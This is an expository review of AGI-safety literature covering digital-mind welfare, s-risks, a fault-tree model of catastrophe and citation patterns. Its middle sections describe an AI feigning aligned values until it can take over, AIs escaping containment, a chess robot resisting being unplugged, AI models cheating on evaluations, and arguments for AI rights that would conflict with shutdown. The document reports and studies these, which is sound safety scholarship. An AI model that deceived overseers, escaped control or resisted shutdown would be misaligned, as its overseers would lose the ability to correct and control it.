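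The main question is whether an emulation has moral status, that is, whether it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates this with a dog whose owner dislikes dogs and lets a visitor kick it. The visitor has not wronged the owner, but he has still done wrong because he has harmed the dog. If a researcher gives electric shocks to an emulated mouse, the question is whether there is anyone to harm.

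Sandberg starts from the aim of brain emulation, which is to copy what a nervous system does. If feelings depend on what a brain does and not on what it is made of, a good enough copy of a mouse's brain will feel pain when the mouse would. Nobody knows whether this is true or can yet test it. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he therefore proposed a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. As BioEdge reports it, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

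For laboratory animals, this means an experiment too cruel for a real mouse is too cruel for an emulated one. Sandberg suggested giving virtual animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out the systems that produce pain. This is easier in software, because a researcher can block a simulated pain signal without the side effects of a drug. He also raised the issue of virtual animals' quality of life. Some people hope emulations will replace animals in research, but if an emulated mouse matters as much as a real one, replacing the real one is an improvement only if the emulated mouse suffers less.

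Deleting an emulation may not be like killing an animal if an identical copy exists or somebody can restart it from a saved file. But a researcher who runs the same painful experiment on a thousand copies may cause a thousand times as much suffering, even if every copy is identical.

Sandberg was firmer about human emulations. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that a suffering emulation of a person would be as bad as a suffering person, and that it is better to assume such emulations feel and have rights, even if we doubt it. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so volunteers would be accepting something like assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Early scans might also produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to care for and might not be allowed to switch off.

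Human emulations would also need new legal protections. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. If one ran a thousand times slower than that, nearly 17 minutes would pass outside for each second it experienced, and it could hardly hold a conversation. Other people could copy, edit or erase an emulation, or read its private thoughts, and somebody might claim to own the scan.

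Critics such as Searle reject the assumption that copying what a brain does also copies its feelings. Sandberg doesn't have to prove them wrong, since a reasonable chance of suffering is enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort. Inverse quotes his paper on another view, that cruelty to animals is wrong because of its effects on people, whether or not animals have moral status. That might be a reason not to torment emulations even if they feel nothing.

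A more practical weakness of the principle of analogy is that it is most reliable for accurate emulations, and the first ones will probably be inaccurate. A flawed copy of a mouse might feel nothing, or it might suffer constantly in a way no mouse ever has, and comparing it with a healthy mouse would not show which. Leaving out the pain system also makes the emulation less like the animal, so it would be of little use for studying pain. Sandberg's recommendations are still sensible when they barely interfere with the research, but they are harder to apply when an experiment depends on the pain system he would leave out.

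### The debate in 2026

In 2026, most of the argument over the moral status of AI is about language models. The 2017 and 2019 special issues each included a paper on the suffering or welfare of digital minds, but neither Sandberg nor most other writers of the time expected the question to arise first for programs trained on text. His principle doesn't apply directly to a language model, because it isn't a copy of a particular brain and so has no original to compare it with.

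*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that some possible AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to that which people deserve. Its first premise is that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them. Its second is that some possible AIs would not differ from people in any relevant way. A skeptic can deny the second premise by claiming that a living body is relevant. Even if the argument works, it does not show that any existing AI qualifies.

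*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a post on LessWrong, tries to connect emulations with existing models. It argues that an emulated person would clearly have moral status, because of the computation rather than the biology. It then cites research that found representations of emotions inside language models, arranged in much the same pattern as human feelings. The post treats this as a necessary condition for moral consideration, not as proof that the models deserve it.

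Skeptics can reply that training on human writing would be expected to produce such representations. A model has to represent anger to predict what an angry person will say next, whether or not it can be angry. A model's reports of its own feelings are also poor evidence, because it was trained on many descriptions of feelings by people who had them. Researchers can at least compare a mouse's nerves and behavior with those of other animals that evolved to feel pain, but there is no agreed test of this kind for a language model.

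Caution about the welfare of AI can also conflict with caution about its dangers. Developers confine models, change their goals and shut them down, partly to keep people safe. Some of these practices may wrong models that have moral status, but granting rights to models without it could make dangerous systems harder to control for no benefit. Some measures avoid the conflict, such as keeping a copy of a model after shutting it down. A right not to be switched off would conflict directly with the safety methods that Omohundro and many later researchers have proposed.

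## What did the special issues of 2017 and 2019 add?

Most of the JETAI papers dealt with how to give a single machine safe goals. The special issues of *Informatica* and *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* paid more attention to outcomes other than extinction and to disagreement among experts. By 2019 the main subject was the people and institutions that would build such machines or try to stop them.

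### How *Informatica* took up superintelligence

*Informatica* is a Slovenian journal that mainly covers intelligent systems. Its editor-in-chief, Matjaž Gams, recalls in his *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017) that colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, helped him find Yampolskiy. Three more guest editors joined over the following weeks: Ryan Carey, a research intern in AI safety at the organization Ought; Matthijs Maas, a PhD fellow in Copenhagen working on law and catastrophic risk; and Nell Watson, an engineer and futurist at Singularity University.

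Gams did not seem very worried himself. He wrote that AI "stubbornly lacks general intelligence" and that people might do better to focus on its technical progress and applications. He also thought that civilization needed AI to progress rapidly to avoid decline or even self-destruction.

Carey, Maas, Watson and Yampolskiy justified the issue in the *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017) by arguing that research on superintelligence cuts across several disciplines, so the most important work "will often have no natural home in any of them". This is a good argument for a special issue, but such work is also hard to referee, because few people know every field that a paper draws on.

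For technical research, the guest editors referred readers to two 2016 agendas published online rather than in journals. One was a MIRI report on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and the other was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The editors did not mention the 2014 JETAI issue, although Yampolskiy had written in it.

The 2017 special issue appeared in December with seven papers. In one, Daniel Eth argued for speeding up work on nanoscale neural probes to make it more likely that the first AGI would be a whole brain emulation. In another, Batin and colleagues surveyed how AI could extend the human lifespan.

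### Futures worse than extinction

Writers on AGI risk had mostly treated human extinction as the worst thing a superintelligence could cause. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that some futures would be worse than an empty one. They defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They described three kinds of outcome:

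- *Astronomical suffering*: at some time, part of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this outweighs all past suffering.
- *Net suffering*: at some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- *Pan-generational net suffering*: the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even when the count includes everyone who will ever live.

If 0.1% of a civilization of ten quadrillion minds lived in torment, ten trillion minds would be suffering, roughly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian, who weighs total happiness against total suffering, might accept this because the other 99.9% could be happy. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommended looking first for measures that reduce s-risks without making extinction more likely, since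 almost everyone could support those.

They thought a superintelligence might cause such suffering in several ways. It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. It might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, which Bostrom called "mind crime". Or its designers might get human values almost right. If an AI had a full description of what people value, a single reversed sign would make it pursue the opposite, whereas an AI that only wants to count grains of sand may kill everyone but has no reason to torment them. They also thought a well-designed superintelligence could prevent suffering that people would otherwise cause, such as the suffering from economic competition in which anxious workers outperform contented ones.

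Sotala and Gloor recommended general alignment research, because hardly anyone's values favor mass suffering. The danger of getting values almost right complicates this advice. Suppose the research cuts the chance of extinction from 50% to 30% and raises the chance of a good outcome from 49% to 68%, but also raises the chance of a near miss from 1% to 2%. Most people would welcome the change, but someone concerned above all with suffering might not. Sotala and Gloor therefore proposed adding fail-safes, such as a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. But they noted that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, a hostile superintelligence could extort concessions by threatening to create more.

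Their argument is least convincing on probability, because they called s-risks comparable to extinction in both likelihood and severity without estimating how likely either was. Much depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer, which nobody knows. They also relied on psychological research showing that bad events affect people more than good ones, though they acknowledged a study in which people in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders would expect. Like Müller's 3%, the argument needs evidence that the outcome is likely enough to matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* later sorted these risks by cause into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes that nobody intervenes to stop.

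### A fault tree for catastrophe

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried to quantify how much an outsider should believe each expert when two disagree about AGI risk. They used published disagreements between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

Their model came from an earlier article in JETAI, outside the special issue. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, borrowed the fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how something like a nuclear power plant could fail. The disaster goes at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. An AND gate means that all the events under it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Barrett and Baum's tree has six main conditions, joined by AND:

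1. Superintelligence is possible through repeated self-improvement.
2. People build a "seed" AI that can begin this process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nobody deters it from acting on them.

The probability of catastrophe is then

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆,

where each factor is the probability of a condition, given that the ones before it hold. Barrett and Baum left the numbers out because they thought that estimating them properly would take a great deal more research. Baum and colleagues filled in three of them and set the rest to 1 for convenience.

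The three they filled in correspond to three disagreements between Bostrom and Goertzel. First, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel replied that keeping up a web of lies is too difficult for an AI below human level, and that such an AI would probably give itself away first. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". Second, Bostrom thought that even careful designers might fail to teach an AI human values, whereas Goertzel thought these values were harder to learn than most concepts but still learnable. Third, Bostrom expected an AI to preserve whatever goals it has, while Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on values such as joy, growth and choice.

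Baum and colleagues chose the illustrative probabilities in the table to represent Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments. Neither man supplied them. The last column shows how Goertzel's total of 10% changes if he accepts Bostrom's figure on only one question.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Goertzel's total with Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.5% |
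| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 19% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | 51% |

The disagreement about teaching values changes the result most. The one about deception is the most dramatic but changes it least, because Baum and colleagues allowed a gap of only 0.1, reasoning that spotting a bad AI early is just one part of containing it. As they acknowledged, the totals are probably too high, since a seed AI may never be built. If the chance of one being built is 10%, the totals fall to 5.1% and 1%, but the order of the three disagreements stays the same.

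Baum and colleagues combined the two views. They gave Goertzel's position 90% of the weight on deception and 70% on teaching values, and gave Bostrom's 90% on whether an AI keeps its goals. The result was 25%, or 26% with equal weights, while the plain average of the two totals is 31%. The plain average is higher because weighting each question separately assumes that being right about one has no bearing on the others. If one of the two understands AI better, he is likely to be right about all three, and the higher figure is more appropriate.

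The shape of the tree can matter more than any of these numbers. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to training. They did not know whether an AI would need all four or just one, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, safety fails 6% of the time when one is enough and 94% of the time when all four are necessary. This 15-fold difference is about three times the gap between Bostrom and Goertzel.

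Baum and colleagues' calculation also omits a danger they mentioned themselves. If superintelligent minds converge on the same values, an AI that starts with good values might drift away from them. Barrett and Baum had counted unstable goals as one way for people to fail, but the 0.4 for Goertzel reflects only the difficulty of teaching values. Suppose people succeed in the other 60% of cases and a fifth of those AIs later drift into dangerous goals. The chance of unsafe goals would then rise from 20% to 32%, and Goertzel's total from 10% to 16%.

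The model is more useful for comparing decisions. Cutting an AI off from the internet makes an escape less likely (lowering P₃), but it also gives the AI fewer chances to learn what people value (raising P₄). Suppose strict confinement cuts the chance of a containment failure by 40%. With Goertzel's figures, if the chance of failing to teach safe goals rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the product of the two probabilities goes from 0.20 to 0.21, so confinement doesn't reduce the risk. With Bostrom's figures, P₄ is already 0.9 and has little room to rise. If it rises to 0.95, the product falls from 0.54 to 0.34. This may help explain why Bostrom favored an isolated international project and Goertzel an open one.

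Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on deception partly because the AI of 2017 could recognize faces but was far from able to outwit people. Later evidence supports Goertzel only in part. METR caught o3 cheating, but the agents that made false promises in Zhang and colleagues' study were far too weak to take over the world. Experiments will also tend to favor his view, because researchers can count only the deceptions they detect.

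Baum and colleagues thought the breakdown of the problem was more informative than the totals. Lohn (2026) similarly points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers have tools for handling uncertainty other than asking experts for a probability of doom.

### Would an intelligence explosion need language?

Condition 2 of the fault tree requires an AI that can improve itself. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) asked what abilities this would take. He argued that each machine in an intelligence explosion has to be able to design its successor without human help and to keep people from interrupting the process. Both tasks require what he called a conceptual-linguistic faculty, which links words to rich, overlapping experience and experience back to words. For example, seeing a bank brings the word "bank" to mind, and the word brings to mind money, mortgages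 and echoing marble lobbies.

A machine without this faculty could not use what people have written. Before it could make better chips, it would have to work out for itself how to mine and refine minerals, build measuring instruments and discover quantum mechanics. It would also misjudge people's plans and be easy to trick.

Jilk concluded that the appearance of such a faculty would warn people that superintelligence was near and might leave them time to stop it. He wrote in 2017 that no AI had one yet. Language models now learn from human writing and use what they learn to write software, so judged by behavior, the faculty has appeared. But Jilk distrusted tests of behavior alone and wanted researchers to examine the mechanism as well. Experts still disagree over whether a model trained mainly on text understands words in his sense, which makes the warning much less useful.

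Jilk's last claim challenges Omohundro. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given property, except for trivial properties. He inferred that a superintelligence could never be certain that an improved version of itself would keep its purposes. It would have to decide how much change to risk, and because it could not use its purposes to settle that question, it would have to examine its values.

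Jilk granted that the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, but he doubted that the machine could fully trust its proof checker. His further claim, that uncertainty would lead the machine to examine itself, is harder to accept. Suppose that Omohundro's chess robot expects 6,000 wins without a successor, and that a successor would win 9,000 games but has a 10% chance of losing interest in chess. Building the successor is worth 8,100 expected wins, so the robot builds it without considering whether chess matters. Jilk's conclusion is more plausible for a machine with vague goals, which would have to work out what they mean before it could compare its options.

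### Two research proposals from Sarma and Hay

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay wrote two papers for *Informatica*, both proposing research that could start immediately. In "Mammalian Value Systems", they divided human values into those that people share with other mammals, those that come from human thought, and those that come from social and cultural history. The reason, according to the *Guest Editors' Introduction*, is that an AI that starts with detailed knowledge of how human values are structured may need fewer examples to learn them. For instance, an AI that already expects mammals to protect their young will quickly understand why a parent stays up with a sick child.

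But mammals also fight over rank and territory, so studying them, like Potapov and Rodionov's method of counting visits, may reveal impulses that people would reject on reflection. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), a follow-up to this work, Sarma and Hay suggested that human values may rest fundamentally on emotions, which still leaves open which emotions an AI should serve.

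The other paper is about Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, pointed out that even such a system could manipulate the person reading its answers. They looked for simple oracles to study and chose computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica, which solve equations and simplify formulas. These systems are fast but have known flaws. Sarma and Hay wanted to combine them with theorem provers, which are more reliable but far more laborious because they derive every step from axioms.

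A program that always simplifies √(x²) to *x* gives the wrong answer when *x* is −3, because the root is 3. A proof that an AI is safe would be invalid if it relied on that step. Sarma and Hay also worried that a more general AI might exploit flaws in a mathematical component to mislead its users.

They dismissed the question-answering systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, as poor models for this research because the underlying technology varied so much and might not last. This was reasonable for Watson, but systems that answer questions in ordinary language later became the most capable general AI and the main subject of safety research. Their interest in machine-checked proof has held up better, and it became central to a 2023 proposal by Omohundro and Tegmark.

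### The turn to coordination

The 2019 special issue of *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* had a narrower theme. Yampolskiy edited it with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, and the ten papers came out as a book the following year. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) explained why AI safety researchers were turning to coordination among developers and governments. If developers cooperated, they could slow down when necessary instead of cutting corners in a race. People also had experience with other high-stakes coordination problems. Finally, rivalry between the major powers was growing, so the chance to shape their relations might not last.

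Turchin, Denkenberger and Green argued most directly for this change of subject. They called a safety method local if it makes one particular AI safe, and global if it prevents a dangerous AI from appearing anywhere. Most proposals had been local. If 20 projects each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 33%. If only half the projects adopted a perfect local method, that chance would fall to 18%, and further research on the method would lower it only if it led more projects to adopt the method.

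"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" grouped the global solutions into four kinds: banning AGI, using the first superintelligence to prevent others, having many AIs police one another, and merging humans with AI. Dewey had discussed some of the same ideas in his chapter of Müller's book. Local solutions are still needed, because an AI that polices the world has to be safe itself, and a ban would probably only delay AGI.

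David Manheim examined what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, even if each works well by itself. He started from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, and identified five kinds of failure:

- *Accidental steering*: several systems together push a situation somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- *Coordination failure*: systems with compatible goals still get in each other's way.
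- *Adversarial misalignment*: one system exploits the situations that another models badly.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: one system controls what another observes.
- *Goal co-option*: one system takes over what another is working toward, for example by hacking it.

Two pricing programs can illustrate accidental steering. Suppose one always charges 27% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they raise prices by about 26% a round, so a $10 book costs roughly $970 after 20 rounds. Neither program has corrupted its goal, so none of the defenses in Yampolskiy's 2014 survey would detect a fault. Manheim thought such failures were already happening and that researchers understood them less well than failures of a single system.

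Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk argued that researchers who recommend AI policies should also study how policies are made, since politics and administration affect which ones governments can adopt and carry out. A treaty that would work perfectly if every country obeyed it may be a worse choice than a modest rule that an existing agency can enforce. This point is familiar in political science, but the 2014 contributors had hardly considered it.

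Ross Gruetzemacher proposed combining many kinds of forecast into a map of possible paths to transformative AI, with probabilities and dates. Such a map addresses one complaint of Armstrong and colleagues by showing the assumptions behind a date, but it cannot address their main complaint, that AGI forecasters get no feedback.

Soenke Ziesche and Yampolskiy examined the welfare of digital minds, which Sandberg had discussed for emulations. They focused on two interests a sentient program might have, avoiding suffering and having a choice about its own deletion. They wanted a science of AI welfare modeled on animal welfare science. That model helps up to a point, because researchers can learn something about a hen's comfort by letting it choose between two kinds of floor, but a program's choice may reflect only what its designers programmed it to choose.

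The article that opens the book, by Meng-Leong How, barely fits the theme. How used software to analyze data from five adaptive learning systems, each in a different school, to help education officials see whether the systems were stressing students or leaving them unprepared for written exams. How classed as superintelligent any system that finds patterns people would miss, and suggested that some tutoring software already qualified because it can teach any number of students around the clock, though such software exceeds people at only one job. How cited six other papers from the issue and presented the work as a kind of coordination, but the connection is mostly in the wording.

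### Who wrote and who checked

| | JETAI, 2014 | *Informatica*, 2017 | *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Authors | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Authors from an earlier issue | None | Sotala, Yampolskiy | Turchin, Denkenberger, Yampolskiy |
| Guest editors with a paper in the issue | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Main subject | The goals and ethics of a machine | Outcomes, and research to improve them | Relations among AIs, developers and governments |

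Yampolskiy is the only person who wrote for all three issues, and only four of the 35 authors wrote for more than one. Watson, a guest editor in 2017, contributed a paper in 2019. The subject changed partly because the editors, Yampolskiy and Duettmann, had asked for work on coordination.

The group of people involved was smaller than the list of authors suggests. Five of the nine people Baum and colleagues thanked for comments on a draft had written for the JETAI issue. The Future of Life Institute, which had helped Gams find Yampolskiy, also funded Baum and colleagues' paper and Jilk's.

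*Informatica*'s rules, printed at the front of *Superintelligence* (Carey, Maas and colleagues, 2017), required approval from at least two referees outside the author's country. Sotala and Gloor thanked two anonymous reviewers. Jilk also thanked two, and credited them with many of his paper's qualifications. Baum and colleagues mentioned no anonymous reviewers. Their co-author Yampolskiy was a guest editor, and the other three guest editors had commented on the draft. The paper may well have gone through the usual refereeing, but none of the guest editors was independent of it.

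The 2019 reviews are less well documented. The journal received How's paper on May 31 and accepted it 53 days later, on July 23. JETAI had taken only four weeks to accept the paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, so speed alone is not a sign of careless refereeing. How's loose definition of superintelligence is better evidence that the editors did not enforce the theme strictly.

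## Who read these papers, and how often were they cited?

Omohundro's paper received most of the article views for the 2014 JETAI issue, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. On June 9, 2015, about 14 months after the first papers went online, the publisher's contents page listed 21,356 views for the nine papers. Omohundro's had 17,559 of these, or 82%. Article views are PDF downloads plus full-text page views on the publisher's site, so someone who looked at the web version and then saved the PDF could be counted twice.

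| Paper | Views | Share of views | Altmetric score | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, on autonomous technology | 17,559 | 82.2% | 148 | 2 |
| Sandberg, on brain emulations | 2,020 | 9.5% | 77 | 1 |
| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, on predictions | 702 | 3.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Brundage, on machine ethics | 526 | 2.5% | 7 | 1 |
| Ted Goertzel, on the path to general AI | 194 | 0.9% | 5 | 1 |
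| Yampolskiy, on utility function security | 144 | 0.7% | None | 1 |
| Potapov and Rodionov, on learned values | 97 | 0.5% | None | 1 |
| Kornai, on Gewirth's argument | 62 | 0.3% | None | 2 |
| Ben Goertzel, on GOLEM | 52 | 0.2% | None | 1 |

The Altmetric score is a weighted count of attention from news stories, blogs and social media. The citation counts come from Crossref, a registry to which publishers send their articles' reference lists. Two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, had the same counts.

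The median paper had 194 views. GOLEM had 52, slightly more than the 46 for a one-page corrigendum to the issue. Müller's editorial had 1,075, more than seven of the nine papers it introduced.

In his editorial for the 2016 book, Müller wrote that the issue had "ca. 20.000" downloads from the journal's site in its first year, and that three of JETAI's five most downloaded papers came from it. The first figure fits the publisher's total if he was counting page views as downloads. But it is misleading about the issue as a whole, because the eight papers other than Omohundro's had only 3,797 views between them. The high rankings mostly reflect how few people usually read JETAI online. After Omohundro's and Sandberg's papers, the most viewed items in the issue were the editorial and the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, with 702 views. If the ranking was also based on page views, an article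 could reach the journal's top five with about a thousand views or fewer.

The publisher could count only visits to its own site, and several authors had posted versions of their papers elsewhere. Omohundro posted most of his paper on his blog, and Armstrong posted his co-written paper on LessWrong. Someone had also summarized the conference version of Kornai's paper in an online forum in 2012, more than a year before the journal version came out. People who already followed the subject may therefore have had no reason to visit the journal's site, so the low figures probably understate how many of them knew the papers.

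### How the chess robot got into the news

Taylor & Francis, which publishes JETAI, promoted Omohundro's paper with a press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* (2014). It opened with a joke that a chess computer might be "a very sore loser" and compared his scenario to the plot of a *Terminator* film. It also listed four of the drives, mentioned his proposal for a sequence of provably safe systems, and linked to a free copy of the paper.

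The joke misstates the argument, because Omohundro's robot has no feelings about losing and would resist an engineer just as hard after a win. The press release quoted him on unplugging but ended the quotation just before he explains the robot's resistance in terms of expected utility.

It worked very well as publicity. The paper went online on April 10, 2014. On April 27, Omohundro (2014) announced in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that it had become JETAI's most downloaded paper ever, and credited the press release and free access. By May 11 it had passed 10,000 downloads, according to *Radio Shows* (Omohundro, 2014). So at least 57% of the views it had by June 2015 came in the first month. Over the next 13 months it averaged no more than about 580 views a month, still far more than any other paper in the issue.

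The timing also helped. *Transcendence*, a film about a computer program that seeks power, opened in mid-April. On May 1, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a warning about AI in *The Independent*, and during the next nine days two American radio shows, *NightSide* and *To the Point*, discussed the subject. Omohundro thought warnings by Hawking and others had created enormous interest in AI safety. The *Independent* article can't explain the download record, though, because the paper already held that record four days before the article appeared.

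Omohundro's blog post links to 17 press items in English, French, Spanish, Dutch and Romanian, but there are fewer independent stories. Three items have nearly the same headline, about preventing an arms race in autonomous systems or weapons. Another item, Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?* (2014), discusses a book by the writer James Barrat and is dated March 31, before the paper was online. Omohundro noted that most of the articles focused on the dangers of uncontrolled AI, while some also covered his ideas for safe development.

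The military news site Defense One ran one of the fuller accounts, *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* (Tucker, 2014). Tucker quoted the passage about unplugging at length, including the part about expected utility that the publisher had left out. He illustrated how narrow a program's model of the world is with Microsoft Excel, which deals only in numbers in cells. He described the scaffolding strategy as slowing down and building in layers, but left out the mathematical proofs that are supposed to make each layer safe. He ended with the US military's interest in lethal autonomous systems.

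Tucker also reproduced Omohundro's formula for rational action but misread it. He took *s*, a possible state of the world, for a "stimulus" that results from the action, and described a feedback loop in which the machine repeats whatever has brought it closer to its goal, as an animal does when it learns from rewards. Omohundro's robot resists being unplugged because it predicts what would follow. A machine that learned only from rewards would have no reason to resist being unplugged for good, since it could never have experienced it.

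Sandberg's paper, the second most viewed, also had a press release, *Can software suffer?* (2014), which the publisher issued in late May. The two papers account for 92% of the issue's views, and the other seven averaged 254 each. This suggests that publicity mattered a great deal, but the publisher may have picked these two because they were the most likely to interest the public. Publicity also can't explain why Omohundro's paper had nearly nine times as many views as Sandberg's, though a robot that fights back had obvious appeal in a month when a similar film was opening.

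The publisher kept using the chess robot, and produced a comic strip about it when *Terminator Genisys* came out in 2015. Omohundro shared the strip in a blog post, *Taylor & Francis Comic Strip* (2015). It reminded one reader of "Moxon's Master", a story Ambrose Bierce wrote more than a century earlier, in which a chess-playing machine kills its maker during a game. The robot in the press release, a sore loser, is more like Bierce's machine than Omohundro's. In June 2019, *How Researchers Changed the World*, a podcast supported by Taylor & Francis, devoted an episode to Omohundro. He was still describing the paper as the most read in JETAI's history.

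In October 2014, Jerry Kaplan's Stanford course on the philosophy, ethics and impact of AI scheduled a discussion of the paper, and Omohundro was due to speak to the class five days later. Courses like this can introduce students to an argument without producing any citations.

### One or two citations each

The June 2015 citation counts have almost no relation to the number of views. Omohundro's paper and Kornai's each had two citations, but Omohundro's had about 17,560 views and Kornai's had about 62.

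Every paper had at least one citation, even the one with 52 views, most likely because a single publication cited all nine. That publication was probably Müller's editorial, which introduces each paper in turn. Crossref does count the editorial as a citing work, since it is the first entry in the *Crossref Citations* list that Cambridge University Press provides for one of its own articles. If the editorial cited each JETAI paper once, it accounts for nine of the eleven citations. Either of the other two, one to Omohundro and one to Kornai, could have come from someone in the same circle.

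Two outside citations is a low number, but JETAI's articles did not usually get many. The journal's 2013 impact factor was 0.527, which means that its articles from the previous two years received an average of about half a citation each during 2013. At that rate, nine papers would collect about five citations in a year. June 2015 was also very early to judge, because someone who read the issue in the summer of 2014 and wrote a paper in response could easily still have been waiting for its publication. JETAI itself had taken a year to put Armstrong and colleagues' paper online after accepting it.

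A count also gives the same weight to a passing mention and to years of work. Kornai's paper had the second-fewest views in the issue, yet it prompted some of the most detailed responses. Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis partly because of it, and the logicians Fuenmayor and Benzmüller carried out the formalization Kornai had called for. The 2012 forum summary took up a different part of the paper. Its three opening points are about setting an acceptable level of risk, using mathematical proof to reach it, and having computers help people check the proof, and they don't mention Gewirth, whose moral argument Kornai wanted to prove.

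### What a survey of AGI safety cited in 2018

By 2018 there was enough research on AGI safety for a survey of it to appear at a leading AI conference. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, was meant to help new researchers enter the field with an accessible and current collection of references. It covers most of the subjects of the JETAI issue, including when AGI might arrive, why it might resist being shut down, how it might corrupt its own reward, and how it could learn what people value. Its text does not cite any of the issue's nine papers.

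The survey cites other publications by eight of the twelve people who wrote in the issue. These include six works Armstrong wrote or co-wrote, on subjects such as how to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. It also cites a 2014 survey by Yampolskiy and Sotala, Brundage on the misuse of AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh on talk of an AI arms race. One of the expert surveys it uses for the date of AGI has Ben and Ted Goertzel as co-authors. It cites Omohundro's 2008 conference paper, "The Basic AI Drives", twice.

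| Subject | Paper in the JETAI issue | Works that Everitt and colleagues cited instead |
|---|---|---|
| Why agents protect themselves and seek resources | Omohundro | Omohundro's 2008 paper; Bostrom's 2012 paper |
| When AGI will come | Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Kurzweil; Chalmers; three expert surveys |
| Agents that seize their own reward | Yampolskiy | Ring and Orseau; Hibbard |
| Whether an agent will keep its goals | Ben Goertzel | Schmidhuber; Omohundro's 2008 paper; Hibbard |
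| How to learn values from people | Potapov and Rodionov | Work on learning a reward function from human actions and choices |

Potapov and Rodionov's absence from the survey is the most surprising. They had tried to give AIXI a way to learn values from others, and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, is one of the survey's three authors. The survey has a section on extensions of AIXI that covers subjects as specialized as self-duplication and suicide.

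Hibbard did much better. Everitt and colleagues cited him for the result that agents with a model of the world and a fixed reward function are much less likely to hijack their reward, the main claim of his JAGI paper. They also listed him among those who had studied whether an agent would want to change its utility function. By then Everitt and other alignment researchers had developed the paper's line of work by formalizing the argument that an agent would not want to and stating the assumptions behind it.

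The survey by Everitt and colleagues cites one of the seven papers in the 2017 *Informatica* issue, which had been out for only a few months. It uses Jilk's idea that progress toward a conceptual-linguistic faculty could be a sign that AGI is near. The survey cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* far more often, eight times in all.

One survey can't show what a whole field was reading. This one leans toward reinforcement learning, and a survey of AI ethics would have had more reason to cite Brundage and Sandberg. It is still fairly strong evidence of neglect, because its purpose was to collect references and it cites so much else by the same people.

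### The 2021 review of the journal literature

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), a team of safety scientists, wanted to know how much formal research on AGI risk had been peer reviewed. They published the results in JETAI as *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. The team was led from a center at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia that studies human factors, or how people and technology work together.

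The reviewers followed standard rules for systematic reviews, which require researchers to decide in advance what they will search for and include. In August 2020 they searched three databases for articles that combined a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "artificial superintelligence" with a word such as "risk" or "safety". This produced 136 results, of which 39 were duplicates. They rejected 80 of the remaining 97 based on the title and abstract, and six more after reading the full text, which left 11. They found five others in the bibliographies of those 11, for a total of 16.

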